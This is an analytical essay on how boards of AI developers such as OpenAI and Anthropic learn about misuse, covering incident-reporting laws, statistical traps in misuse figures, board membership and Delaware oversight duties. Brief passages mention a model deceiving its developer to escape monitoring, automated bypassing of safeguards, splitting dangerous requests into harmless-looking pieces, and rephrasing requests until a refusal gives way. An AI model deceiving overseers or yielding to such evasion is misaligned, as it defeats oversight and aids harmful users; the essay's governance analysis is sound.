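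Under SB 53, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must let certain employees report anonymously that the company's activities pose a serious danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. SB 53 sets no deadline for telling directors about an incident.

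This protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An investigator who works on biological weapons would probably qualify, but one who works on romance scams might not. An employee who makes a complaint gets monthly updates on the company's investigation, while directors may have to wait for the quarterly report. If the employee complains the day after a quarterly report, they could get two or perhaps three updates before the company has to show the directors the complaint.

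Outsiders can't always tell which companies these rules cover. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) found that, as of January 26, 2026, OpenAI was the only developer publicly known to exceed both the computing and revenue thresholds. Others may well have crossed them without saying so, and the list has probably grown since. Anthropic handles SB 53's requirements in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

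Those compliance documents could require more reporting to directors than the law does. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers how they respond to incidents and govern themselves. If a company wrote that its board would hear of every critical safety incident within 48 hours, California could fine it for taking a week. But a company may publish a framework with no such promise.

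New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter deadline. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amends the act, developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. The definition of an incident is the same as California's, and the reporting rules don't mention directors.

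Illinois also has a 72-hour deadline, and it has copied and extended California's rules for informing the board. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must give officers and directors quarterly summaries of employees' disclosures. This requirement takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York has no whistleblower provisions.

These three state laws may not last. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a draft federal bill that would override state AI laws. In October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed all three as enacted.

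The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2, 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could start enforcing them on August 2, 2026. Developers can show compliance by following the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, gives two of the deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A developer has two days if its model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach.

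According to BCLP, the code also provides for clear responsibilities for overseeing the most serious risks, with oversight "at senior management level, where appropriate". Putting someone senior in charge should help staff know whom to tell, but it doesn't guarantee that the outside directors hear within two days, or five. At OpenAI, the directors of an Irish subsidiary are responsible for this oversight under European law, and they may not have the power to stop a release.

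It can also be hard to tell what counts as a serious incident in Europe. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the code leaves the criteria for reporting unclear, which gives companies some leeway. To encourage reporting, the Commission has stated that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it is unclear whether that will hold in practice. If it doesn't, lawyers have a reason to advise against reporting in doubtful cases.

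| Rule | Deadline | Who must hear | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Risk Report | Every 3–6 months | Board and trust | In force, voluntary |
| Anthropic: substantiated breach with a material safety risk | "Promptly" | Board | In force, voluntary |
| SB 53: critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority if danger is imminent | In force |
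| SB 53: employees' disclosures | At least quarterly | Officers and directors | In force |
| RAISE Act: critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | New York's Department of Financial Services, or an appropriate authority if danger is imminent | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois: employees' disclosures | Quarterly | Officers and directors | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| EU code: serious incidents | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office | Voluntary code |

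### When the regulator hears first

Suppose that in February 2027 an unsupervised AI agent attacks a payment network and causes $1.5 billion in property damage. At noon on a Monday, the developer's staff work out what happened. The developer must report to New York by noon on Thursday and to California within 15 days. If the attack also seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure in Europe, the developer should report to the AI Office by Wednesday under the code. None of these deadlines covers telling the developer's directors, so the company could meet all of them before its board knew about the attack.

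The chief executive would surely call the board about a disaster this large, if only because the directors would see it on the news, so a legal deadline for telling them would add little. A deadline might help more with an incident that never makes the news, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. Staff could report that to a regulator as a technical matter, and the public could not see the report, because California exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public records requests. Even the state's legislators may get redacted versions (CalMatters, 2025). According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the first annual summary of these incidents is due on January 1, 2027. SB 53 requires the summary to be anonymized, so directors couldn't count on identifying their own company in it.

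Most misuse falls below all of these thresholds. If a banned fraudster returns ten times, the company may not have to tell a regulator or a director. In such cases, the main legal reason for directors to hear about the misuse is their duty under Delaware law to set up a reporting system.

### Would more frequent reports bury directors in noise?

Reporting more often, the obvious remedy, could give directors more to read but leave them understanding less. Anthropic's experience with testing gives this concern some support. Under the first version of its safety framework, the company tested its models comprehensively every three months. It found that this schedule forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more thorough testing and better methods, so in October 2024 it lengthened the interval to as much as six months.

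This is good evidence that a tight schedule can lower the quality of tests, but weaker evidence about misuse findings, because investigators write up serious cases anyway and listing the month's cases on one page should take hours, not weeks. A one-page monthly report and a three-page quarterly report both give directors 12 pages a year to read, but a case found just after a report went out would wait about one month for the next monthly report, instead of three for the next quarterly one.

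The drawback of monthly numbers is that they fluctuate more. Suppose serious cases arrive independently, at an average of four a month. The monthly count will typically differ from that average by about two (√4), or 50%. The quarterly count averages 12 and typically differs by about 3.5 (√12), or 29%. A director who sees three cases one month and six the next may conclude that misuse has doubled when the underlying rate hasn't changed. Showing a 12-month total alongside the monthly count would help.

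The objection is stronger against urgent alerts. Suppose a company handles 1,000 misuse cases a quarter, and five of them need a director's immediate attention. Its trigger catches four of the five but also goes off for 2% of the other 995. Directors would get about 24 alerts a quarter, nearly two a week, and only one in six would need their immediate attention. They would probably stop reading the alerts carefully. If the trigger went off for only 0.2% of the other cases, directors would get about six alerts a quarter, four of them urgent.

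A trigger for urgent reports worded as "any serious misuse" would produce too many alerts, and investigators would interpret it in different ways. A narrower trigger might be that someone banned for weapons work has returned, or that a filter was not running even though the company had told directors it was active. Staff can check either one without guessing how much harm will follow.

More frequent reports might have made no difference to the Tumbler Ridge case. Directors could have received at least two quarterly reports between the ban and the shooting, and staff who left the account out of those would probably have left it out of monthly ones too. A rule requiring an urgent report whenever staff seriously disagree about calling the police could have brought the case to directors within days. Such disagreements are probably rare enough for directors to read about every one.

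## Whether directors can interpret misuse evidence

Suppose a company tells its board that it banned 2,000 accounts for misuse this quarter, up from 1,000 last quarter. Misuse may have doubled. If the company caught 20% of misusers in both quarters, their total number rose from 5,000 to 10,000, and the number not caught rose from 4,000 to 8,000. Or the total may have stayed at 5,000 while the share caught rose from 20% to 40%, in which case the number not caught fell from 4,000 to 3,000. Both cases produce the same ban counts, but a director might want to delay a product launch in the first and congratulate the staff in the second.

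A few more figures would let directors tell the two explanations apart. The easiest way to get one is to run last quarter's filters on this quarter's traffic, which shows what the company would have caught if it hadn't improved them. Staff could also set up 200 test accounts that imitate known kinds of misuse, without telling the investigators, and count how many get banned. Tips from victims, police and other companies also help, especially when they identify accounts the company had missed. The table assumes that outsiders report 2% of all misusers, whether or not the company has caught them.

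| Figure | If misuse doubled | If detection doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1,000 → 2,000 | 1,000 → 2,000 |
| Misusers not caught | 4,000 → 8,000 | 4,000 → 3,000 |
| Bans this quarter with last quarter's filters | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Test accounts caught, out of 200 | 40 → 40 | 40 → 80 |
| Outside tips about accounts the company missed | 80 → 160 | 80 → 60 |

None of these figures is exact. If investigators caught 80 of the 200 test accounts, the detection rate would be 40%, give or take about 7 percentage points, which implies about 4,300 to 6,000 misusers. The true number is probably higher, because real misusers invent tricks that the test accounts don't imitate. Rerunning old filters works only where the company has kept the conversations, and the chikungunya platform's operators deliberately used a service that keeps none.

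The director should also ask how many customers the company has and how many different people were behind the banned accounts. If misuse and the number of customers both doubled, a customer is no more likely to be a fraudster than before. If one operator opened 1,000 of the banned accounts, the increase has little to do with how many people misuse the models.

### Other ways to misread the figures

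A report of zero cases can mislead directors even more than a report that cases have doubled. Suppose five groups sought help with a biological weapon. If the company catches 20% of such users, the chance that it missed all five is about 33% (0.8⁵). If it catches half, the chance is about 3%. A board paper that reports no weapons cases is therefore reassuring only if it also gives some idea of the detection rate, which is hardest to estimate for rare and careful users.

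Refusal rates have a similar weakness. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, a user who rephrases the same request 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.9²⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. A director who reads "90% refused" may think that nine out of ten misusers got no answer, when most of those who kept rephrasing got at least one.

Directors also need to know how much the model helped, but investigators often have to guess. They can read what a user asked, but they seldom know what the user already knew or did afterward. If a scam brought in $1 million and the scammer would have made $800,000 without AI, the model contributed $200,000 of harm, but investigators can only estimate the $800,000. Managers responsible for safeguards have a reason to prefer a low estimate of the model's contribution, and a threat intelligence team that wants a larger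 budget has a reason to prefer a high one. A director can at least ask what the user got from the model that a search engine or a competitor's model wouldn't have provided.

The cases developers publish can mislead directors in a different way, because staff choose them for being new or striking. Suppose a company bans 2,000 accounts, 1,990 of them for fraud and spam and ten for weapons work, then publishes ten cases, three of them about weapons. A director who remembers the published report might think that 30% of misuse involves weapons, when only 0.5% of the banned accounts did. The selection isn't dishonest, and a rare weapons case may deserve more of the board's time than a thousand spam accounts. But directors who also read 20 case files chosen at random would get a better idea of what investigators normally see, including the dull cases where nobody could work out what the user wanted.

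Uncertainty about attribution compounds when a summary combines several cases. If investigators are 70% confident in each of ten cases that the user worked for a government, a summary of "ten state-linked operations" is probably wrong. On average, three of the ten would not be state-linked, and the chance that all ten are is about 3% (0.7¹⁰) if the errors are independent. Directors can often make a decision without knowing who the user worked for. The same identity checks might stop both a contractor and a spy, so a board considering those checks usually doesn't need to know which one it faces. Attribution matters more if the company is about to accuse a government publicly.

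### Who sits on OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more AI expertise than either of Anthropic's bodies. Its chair, Zico Kolter, heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department. When he joined the board, OpenAI (2024) noted that his team had recently shown how automated methods could bypass large language models' safeguards. He is therefore unlikely to accept a refusal rate without questioning it.

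Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers. He also founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body where he has worked on evaluating frontier models, including for capabilities that affect national security. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will recuse himself as a government adviser from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This avoids a conflict of interest, but presumably also means he won't learn from new government tests of competitors' models.

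Christiano seems unlikely to defer to management. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. His main concern is thus what AI systems might do by themselves rather than what fraudsters do with them, and he may want the committee to spend more of its limited time on loss of control than on misuse.

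Paul Nakasone, who once led the National Security Agency, is the obvious person to ask about attribution. The other members OpenAI named in September 2024 were Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora, and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. The Foundation's announcement about Christiano mentions only him and Kolter, so it does not confirm whether Nakasone, D'Angelo and Seligman were still members.

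All of them serve part-time. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business. The restructuring agreements let the nonprofit borrow the company's employees, who could rerun a filter or pull 20 case files but would presumably return to work for the managers whose figures they had checked. The campaign has asked OpenAI to publish specific numbers on the committee's funding, personnel and access to the company's technology.

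### Who sits on Anthropic's board and trust

The vacant seat on Anthropic's board had belonged to Jay Kreps, a technology executive who resigned in May 2026, and loops presumed that he had a conflict of interest. Dario Amodei appears to be the only director who has worked as an AI researcher, so he is the one best able to answer the board's questions about the models, but he is also the chief executive whom the other directors are supposed to supervise.

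In late October 2026 the board's safety and risk committee had two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carried a Reuters story. Narasimhan is a physician and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic says he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines there. He should be able to follow the biology cases. The drug industry also has to interpret figures much like the number of banned accounts. Reports of a medicine's side effects can double because more people are taking it, because it has become more dangerous, or because doctors have started paying attention.

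Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, and deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term. He has extensive experience with large organizations whose managers want their figures to look good. The remaining directors are Daniela Amodei; Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and the board's lead independent director; and Yasmin Razavi, an investor.

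The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that four were filled after Stubbs joined on October 21. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, who joined in July, led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive.

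Stubbs's research is relevant here. He belonged to a team that used supernovae, or exploding stars, to show that the universe's expansion is speeding up. Telescopes miss the faintest supernovae, so a search may find more of them only because it has become more sensitive. Astronomers can estimate what they miss by adding artificial supernovae to their images and counting how many their software finds. Planting test accounts uses the same idea. Stubbs also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense. He advised Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences on generative AI until shortly before his appointment, and The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reported that he had helped the faculty get access to models including Claude.

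Anthropic's S-1 filing lists the trustees' intended areas of expertise as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current trustees cover the last three well, but none of them is primarily an AI safety researcher. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". It is unclear what staff the trustees or the board's safety committee have, although the trust can fill some gaps in its knowledge by ordering an outside review of a Risk Report.

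### Specialists or good questions

The main argument for having AI specialists as directors is that generalists have to ask management what the evidence means. If a manager tells Liddell that a new filter blocks 99% of dangerous biology requests, he may not think to ask whether the testers split requests into harmless-looking pieces, as the Iranian malware developer did. Kolter probably would. A specialist can also tell when a manager exaggerates how hard a safeguard would be to build.

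Anthropic's choices of directors reflect a different view, that a board can hire technical advisers but its directors must themselves be willing to tell a chief executive that his answer isn't good enough. When Anthropic appointed Liddell, Daniela Amodei said his judgment and experience were exactly what the company sought in a director. In support of Narasimhan, she said he had spent years getting powerful technology to people safely in a heavily regulated industry.

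AI specialists also come from a small field in which many people have worked for, advised or funded one another. Christiano once worked for the company he now oversees, which helps him know whom to call but could make it harder for him to blame old colleagues. Generalists have ties too, as Cuéllar's move from the trust to Anthropic's management shows. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, as saying that choosing five trustees for such consequential decisions was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

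The banned-accounts example suggests that both views are partly right. A director needs no knowledge of machine learning to ask whether misuse or detection rose, and an astronomer, a drug company executive or a central banker should think to ask it. But judging whether 200 test accounts resemble real misuse takes specialist knowledge. One or two specialists are probably enough, provided they don't work for management. OpenAI's committee meets that standard, but the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board doesn't unless it has outside advisers whom the company hasn't announced.

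### What studies of expert directors found

There are too few AI safety committees for a statistical study, but researchers have studied financial experts on audit committees for decades. Agrawal and Chadha (2005), in *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals*, compared 159 American companies that had to correct their published earnings with 159 similar companies that did not. Corrections were much less likely at companies with an independent financial expert on the board or audit committee. The overall independence of the board or committee made no detectable difference.

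That result favors specialists, but Abbott, Parker and Peters (2004) found a role for independence as well. In *Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements*, they matched 88 companies that had corrected their annual results with 88 that had not. Corrections were less common where the audit committee was independent, met often or had at least one financial expert. Both studies picked half of their companies because something had gone wrong, so their results show which companies were more prone to errors but not how often an ordinary company makes one. Well-run companies may also find it easier to recruit experts, so the experts may not be the reason these companies made fewer errors.

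The type of expertise seems to matter too. *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?* (DeFond, Hann and Hu, 2005) examined share prices over the three days around 702 appointments of outside directors to audit committees. Prices rose when the new member was an accounting expert but did not react when the new member had broader financial experience, for example as a chief executive. These price changes reflect what investors expected of the directors, not how the directors later performed. Still, a rough equivalent for misuse would be that a board gains more from a former fraud investigator than from a former head of a software company.

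Expertise can also lead a board to take more risk. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2007–2008 crisis and performed worse during it. Those directors may have understood the risks and accepted them because stockholders stood to gain. An AI specialist who is confident in a safeguard might likewise approve a release that a worried generalist would have delayed.

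Evidence on cybersecurity is thinner and harder to interpret. *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker, Smith and Young, 2016) examines breaches that companies reported between 2005 and 2014. Companies with a technology committee on the board were more likely to report a breach than companies without one, though the difference was smaller once the committee had been in place for some time. A new committee is unlikely to make a company easier to hack. Companies may set one up because they are already under attack, or the committee may help them find and report breaches they would otherwise have missed. The same problem arises with banned accounts, and it means that a good misuse committee could make its company's record look worse at first.

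In 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed that companies disclose which directors had cybersecurity expertise. It dropped the proposal in 2023 after companies argued that directors with broad experience of managing risk can oversee security without being specialists, as they do with other technical subjects.

These findings apply only loosely to AI. An accounting expert can compare a company's figures with detailed rules, an outside auditor has already examined them, and a later correction makes an error public. AI developers have no common rules for counting misuse and are not required to have their counts audited. They rarely publish corrections, although Anthropic did so when it raised the risk rating it had given in February. Researchers would also struggle to measure how well a safety committee had done its job. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker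 that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it has to publish so little.

### Making the evidence easier to read

Companies can make up for some of their directors' inexperience by writing better board papers. The easiest improvement is to state confidence in numbers. One reader may take "medium confidence" to mean 50% and another 80%, while "about 65%" leaves less room for misunderstanding. Numbers also let directors check the investigators' accuracy without knowing anything about AI. Suppose investigators make ten predictions in a year, each with 80% confidence, that a banned operator will return within a month. If about eight operators return, directors can trust the next such estimate, but if only three do, they should discount it.

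Dissent is more useful to directors when it comes with a reason and a way to test it. Directors can do more with "Two investigators think the operator has already returned, and checking payment records would take a week" than with "Two investigators disagreed," because they can ask for the check.

An independent analyst can check how reliable the severity ratings are by rereading a random sample of cases. Suppose investigators rated 1,800 cases as low severity, and the analyst rereads 50 of them and would have rated five higher. That suggests that about 180 of the 1,800 should be rated higher, though with such a small sample the figure could be anywhere from about 60 to 390. Even 60 would justify a closer look, and rereading 50 files might take the analyst a week or two.

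OpenAI has begun letting outsiders work inside the company in a similar way. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The announcement does not mention rereading misuse case files as part of their work, but an assessor who tests the monitoring systems could help directors estimate how much misuse those systems miss.

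Outside readers also need employees who will tell them which figures to doubt. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, wrote to the Safety and Security Committee about this. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that safety staff depend on close work with outside experts, and that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak and operate as they used to. They were a party to the dispute they described. But if they are right about the fear, the outside readers who give the committee a second interpretation of the evidence may have heard only the company's official one.

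## What Delaware law requires directors to know

Delaware law requires directors to try, in good faith, to have a system that brings serious risks to their attention, and to respond to what they learn from it. It doesn't require them to read any particular misuse finding. The standard is low, and stockholders who sue over it usually lose unless the company itself broke a law. This duty applies to the directors of OpenAI and Anthropic, but not to those of Microsoft, which is a Washington corporation, or SpaceX, which moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

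### Two ways to breach the duty

Lawyers call these suits Caremark claims, after a 1996 case about a health care company whose sales staff had bribed doctors. The directors had no part in the bribery, but the judge, William Allen, wrote that they had to try in good faith to make sure the company had an adequate reporting system.

Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court turned this into two tests. *In re TransUnion Derivative Stockholder Litigation* (Will, 2024), a Delaware Court of Chancery decision, quotes both. Directors breach their duty if they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls". They also breach it if they had a system but "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations", for instance by ignoring its warnings, which lawyers call red flags.

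Under both tests, the stockholder has to show that the directors knew they weren't doing their job. Carelessness, even gross negligence, isn't enough, because most companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for it. A director who doesn't think to ask about misuse for a year has been careless, but telling the threat intelligence team to stop sending reports so that the board won't have to act on them is bad faith.

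### What was missing at Blue Bell and Boeing

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a stockholder sued the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, a large ice cream manufacturer, after a 2015 listeria outbreak in which three people died. The company had recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workers. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular process requiring managers to report on food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed, although the stockholder had not shown that the directors ignored a specific warning. Meson, a corporate counsel at an investment bank, reads the decision to mean that a board can't let management choose when to report on a risk this central to the business.

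Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* notes that Blue Bell was privately held. An AI developer's directors therefore owe this duty even before the company goes public.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing's stockholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that directors received no regular safety reports, and that they failed to act after the first crash. In 2021 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the claim. Management had sometimes told the directors about safety, but *Red Flags Everywhere!*, a guide for directors from the law firm MoFo, concludes from the case that occasional updates may not be enough for a "mission critical" risk.

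Both courts decided only that the complaints were strong enough to continue. Neither found at trial that the directors had breached their duty. The Boeing case reached a settlement hearing in February 2022.

### SolarWinds and TransUnion

The software company SolarWinds seems a closer comparison for AI misuse, because outside criminals caused the harm. Russian hackers hid malicious code in updates to its main product, which exposed up to 18,000 customers. The stock lost almost 40% of its value. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the stockholders' suit in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022).

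SolarWinds had two board committees responsible for cybersecurity. One heard a briefing in February 2019 and planned a follow-up that never took place. According to the complaint, neither committee told the full board anything about cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company's stock market listing and its discovery of the attack. Glasscock called the committees' conduct "far from ideal" in hindsight and the reporting "subpar". He did not infer bad faith, because the committees weren't shams and at least one had discussed cybersecurity.

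The stockholders also pointed to two warnings that employees had received. In 2017 a security specialist complained to managers about the company's security. In November 2019 an outsider told the IT staff that SolarWinds had been using the password "solarwinds123". The stockholders did not allege that either warning had reached the directors, so Glasscock held that the directors could not have ignored the warnings in bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in May 2023, according to SC Media (2023).

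The duty of oversight may not bring misuse findings to the board. Directors can't be liable for consciously ignoring a finding that nobody passed on to them. They risk liability only if the lack of reports is so complete that it looks deliberate.

The directors in the TransUnion case won even though they knew a great deal about the company's dispute with its regulator. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had agreed in 2017 to change its advertising and billing under an order from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. It set aside $13.9 million for customers and paid a $3 million penalty. The CFPB later objected that the company had not fully complied, citing details such as a heading in too small a font and a missing check box. Stockholders argued that because the directors knew about the dispute, they must have wanted the company to break the law.

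Will rejected this argument. Board records showed that managers had regularly told the directors and their audit and compliance committee about the order and efforts to comply with it. A lawyer who had worked for the regulator had also advised the company that it could wait for approval of its compliance plan before making further changes. "Imperfect compliance is not bad faith," Will wrote. A developer's directors would have a similar defense if they heard that a banned user had returned, approved stricter identity checks and later learned that the checks had failed.

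### The executives below the board

Officers, the senior executives who run a company, have had a similar duty since January 2023, when Vice Chancellor Travis Laster decided *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023). Stockholders had sued McDonald's former head of human resources, alleging that he ignored sexual harassment at the company and took part in it. Laster held that officers must either deal with red flags in their own area or report them upward. An officer who receives credible information that the company is breaking the law can't dismiss it as someone else's responsibility.

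Even so, Laster dismissed the claims against the directors that March because the complaint did not support an inference of bad faith, according to JD Supra. He then dismissed the claim against the executive too (Duane Morris, 2023), because the stockholders had not first asked the board to sue him and could not show that asking would have been pointless.

At an AI developer, the executives' duty to report problems may bring more findings to the board than the directors' own duty does, because executives are more likely to see them. If the executive in charge of safeguards receives 40 memos in a year about banned users who return and sends none of them to the board, the directors can say they never saw the memos, but the executive can't. A stockholder would still have to show that the executive withheld the memos in bad faith, and a sincere belief that the cases were too minor for the board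 would probably be a good defense.

### A board that hears only about release tests

Suppose a developer releases six models a year, and its directors get a thorough briefing on safety tests before each release but hear nothing about how people misuse the models afterward. Under the first test, a stockholder would compare them to Blue Bell's directors, who received no regular reports about the risk that mattered most.

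The directors would answer that they heard about AI safety six times a year, while at SolarWinds one committee heard a single briefing on cybersecurity and the full board heard none. They would probably win, because a court would likely see the release briefings as a reporting system with a gap in it, and Glasscock distinguished a poor system from the absence of one.

The answer could change if staff had told the directors about the gap. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, which applies these cases to AI that improves itself, argues that bad faith is easier to show when directors received specific advice about a risk and went ahead without demanding adequate reports. A slide with the words "these tests do not measure misuse after release" could count as such advice, especially if the directors then declined an offer of regular misuse reports.

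The second test is easier for the directors to meet, because no misuse warning reached them. A board can therefore meet the legal minimum while knowing too little to supervise misuse.

An oversight suit over the account that OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting would face the same difficulty unless a director had known about the account, because a court would not infer bad faith from ignorance alone. A suit over a second such case would be different, because every director has now heard of the first. Boeing's directors were in a similar position after the first 737 MAX crash in October 2018.

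### Whose law was broken?

Delaware judges distinguish compliance risk, the risk that a company will break the law, from business risk, the risk that it will lose money or customers. Directors may not knowingly let the company break the law, but judges mostly leave them to decide how much business risk to accept. *2024 Caremark Developments*, a review of recent decisions from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, found that liability generally applies only to compliance risks, and only in extreme circumstances.

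Misuse looks at first like a business risk. Glasscock wrote that how much effort to put into stopping outside criminals is a business judgment unless a law or regulation requires that effort. He accepted that cybersecurity is "mission critical" for online service providers, but the official guidance the stockholders cited did not require any particular security measure. He also quoted an earlier decision about a data breach at Marriott, in which the judge stressed that the company was the victim of a crime, not the perpetrator.

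A developer can't make quite the same argument, because the criminal is its customer and may have paid for the tool. But Delaware courts have dealt with customers' crimes before, and the result seems to depend on what the law required of the company. *Stone v. Ritter* began with two men who ran an investment fraud through accounts at AmSouth, a bank. AmSouth paid $50 million in fines and penalties because it had failed in its own legal duty to report suspicious transactions, a violation separate from its customers' fraud. The directors won because the bank had a reasonable reporting system.

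Two other cases that Will cites fit this pattern. Directors of MoneyGram, a money transfer company, knew that criminals were using its services for fraud and money laundering, but the court dismissed the claim because they had responded. In a case about prescription opioids, a judge found that Walmart's directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability because the board had not made the company change how it distributed the drugs, even under threat of a criminal indictment.

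By this reasoning, most AI misuse is still a business risk for the developer. The operators of the fake dating apps probably broke several laws, but no law clearly required Anthropic to detect them. Some misuse does create legal duties for the company. For example, US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they discover, and sanctions law restricts whom they may serve. A director who learned that the company was ignoring either duty could not treat this as an ordinary business decision.

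California's SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, among other duties. If a framework promises that biology filters will run on every platform, and managers leave them off on one for four months, the company may have broken the law even if nobody used the model to make a weapon. Keeping the filters on would then be a matter of legal compliance, and a stockholder could ask what system the board had for learning whether they were on.

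SB 53 therefore changes what Delaware law requires directors to know about catastrophic misuse, but hardly changes what they must know about ordinary fraud. Stockholders would have little to recover from a fine alone, because the maximum of $1 million per violation is a small loss for companies of this size. A suit would be worthwhile mainly if the same failure also led to large payments to victims or a fall in revenue. If Congress overrode SB 53, as a draft federal bill would do, stockholders would lose much of the argument it gives them.

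Stanford Law School advises general counsel to present AI safety to the board as a compliance and safety obligation rather than a business risk. This would probably make directors take it more seriously, but it would also make them easier to sue. A general counsel who wants above all to protect the directors therefore has a reason to present it as a business risk.

### Who can sue

People harmed by misuse can't bring an oversight suit. Directors owe the duty to the company, so the claim belongs to the company, and any money the directors pay goes to it. A stockholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must normally first ask the board to sue, or show that asking would be futile because at least half of the directors couldn't judge the request impartially. The usual argument for futility is that those directors would be deciding whether to sue themselves.

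Turnover on the board can therefore make a suit harder to bring. On a seven-member board, the stockholder must show a substantial likelihood of liability, or some other conflict, for at least four directors. If three directors joined after the failure, the stockholder must show this for all four of the others. The stockholder must also allege specific facts before getting access to the company's emails or questioning anyone under oath. Allen called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

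To sue, stockholders generally must also have owned shares when the failure happened. People who first bought Anthropic stock when it went public in November 2026 would therefore have trouble suing over how its directors handled the chikungunya platform that summer. Employees and investors who already held shares would not have that problem.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), as is OpenAI's business. Directors of a PBC have the same duty of oversight as other directors. They must also balance the public's interests against stockholders', but Delaware law lets only stockholders with a minimum stake sue them for doing this badly. In a private company the minimum is 2% of the shares, which would be worth $10 billion if the company were worth $500 billion. In a listed company it is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

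Directors who get the balance wrong are also unlikely to owe damages. Unless the company's charter provides otherwise, getting it wrong does not by itself count as bad faith for a director without a conflict of interest, so the usual protection from damages applies.

A public benefit corporation's (PBC's) purpose might still help a stockholder under the first oversight test. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly, and a stockholder could argue that preventing serious misuse is as central to its business as food safety is to an ice cream maker's. A judge might accept that and still ask which law the company had broken. The PBC form gives directors more freedom to spend money on investigating misuse but does little to require it.

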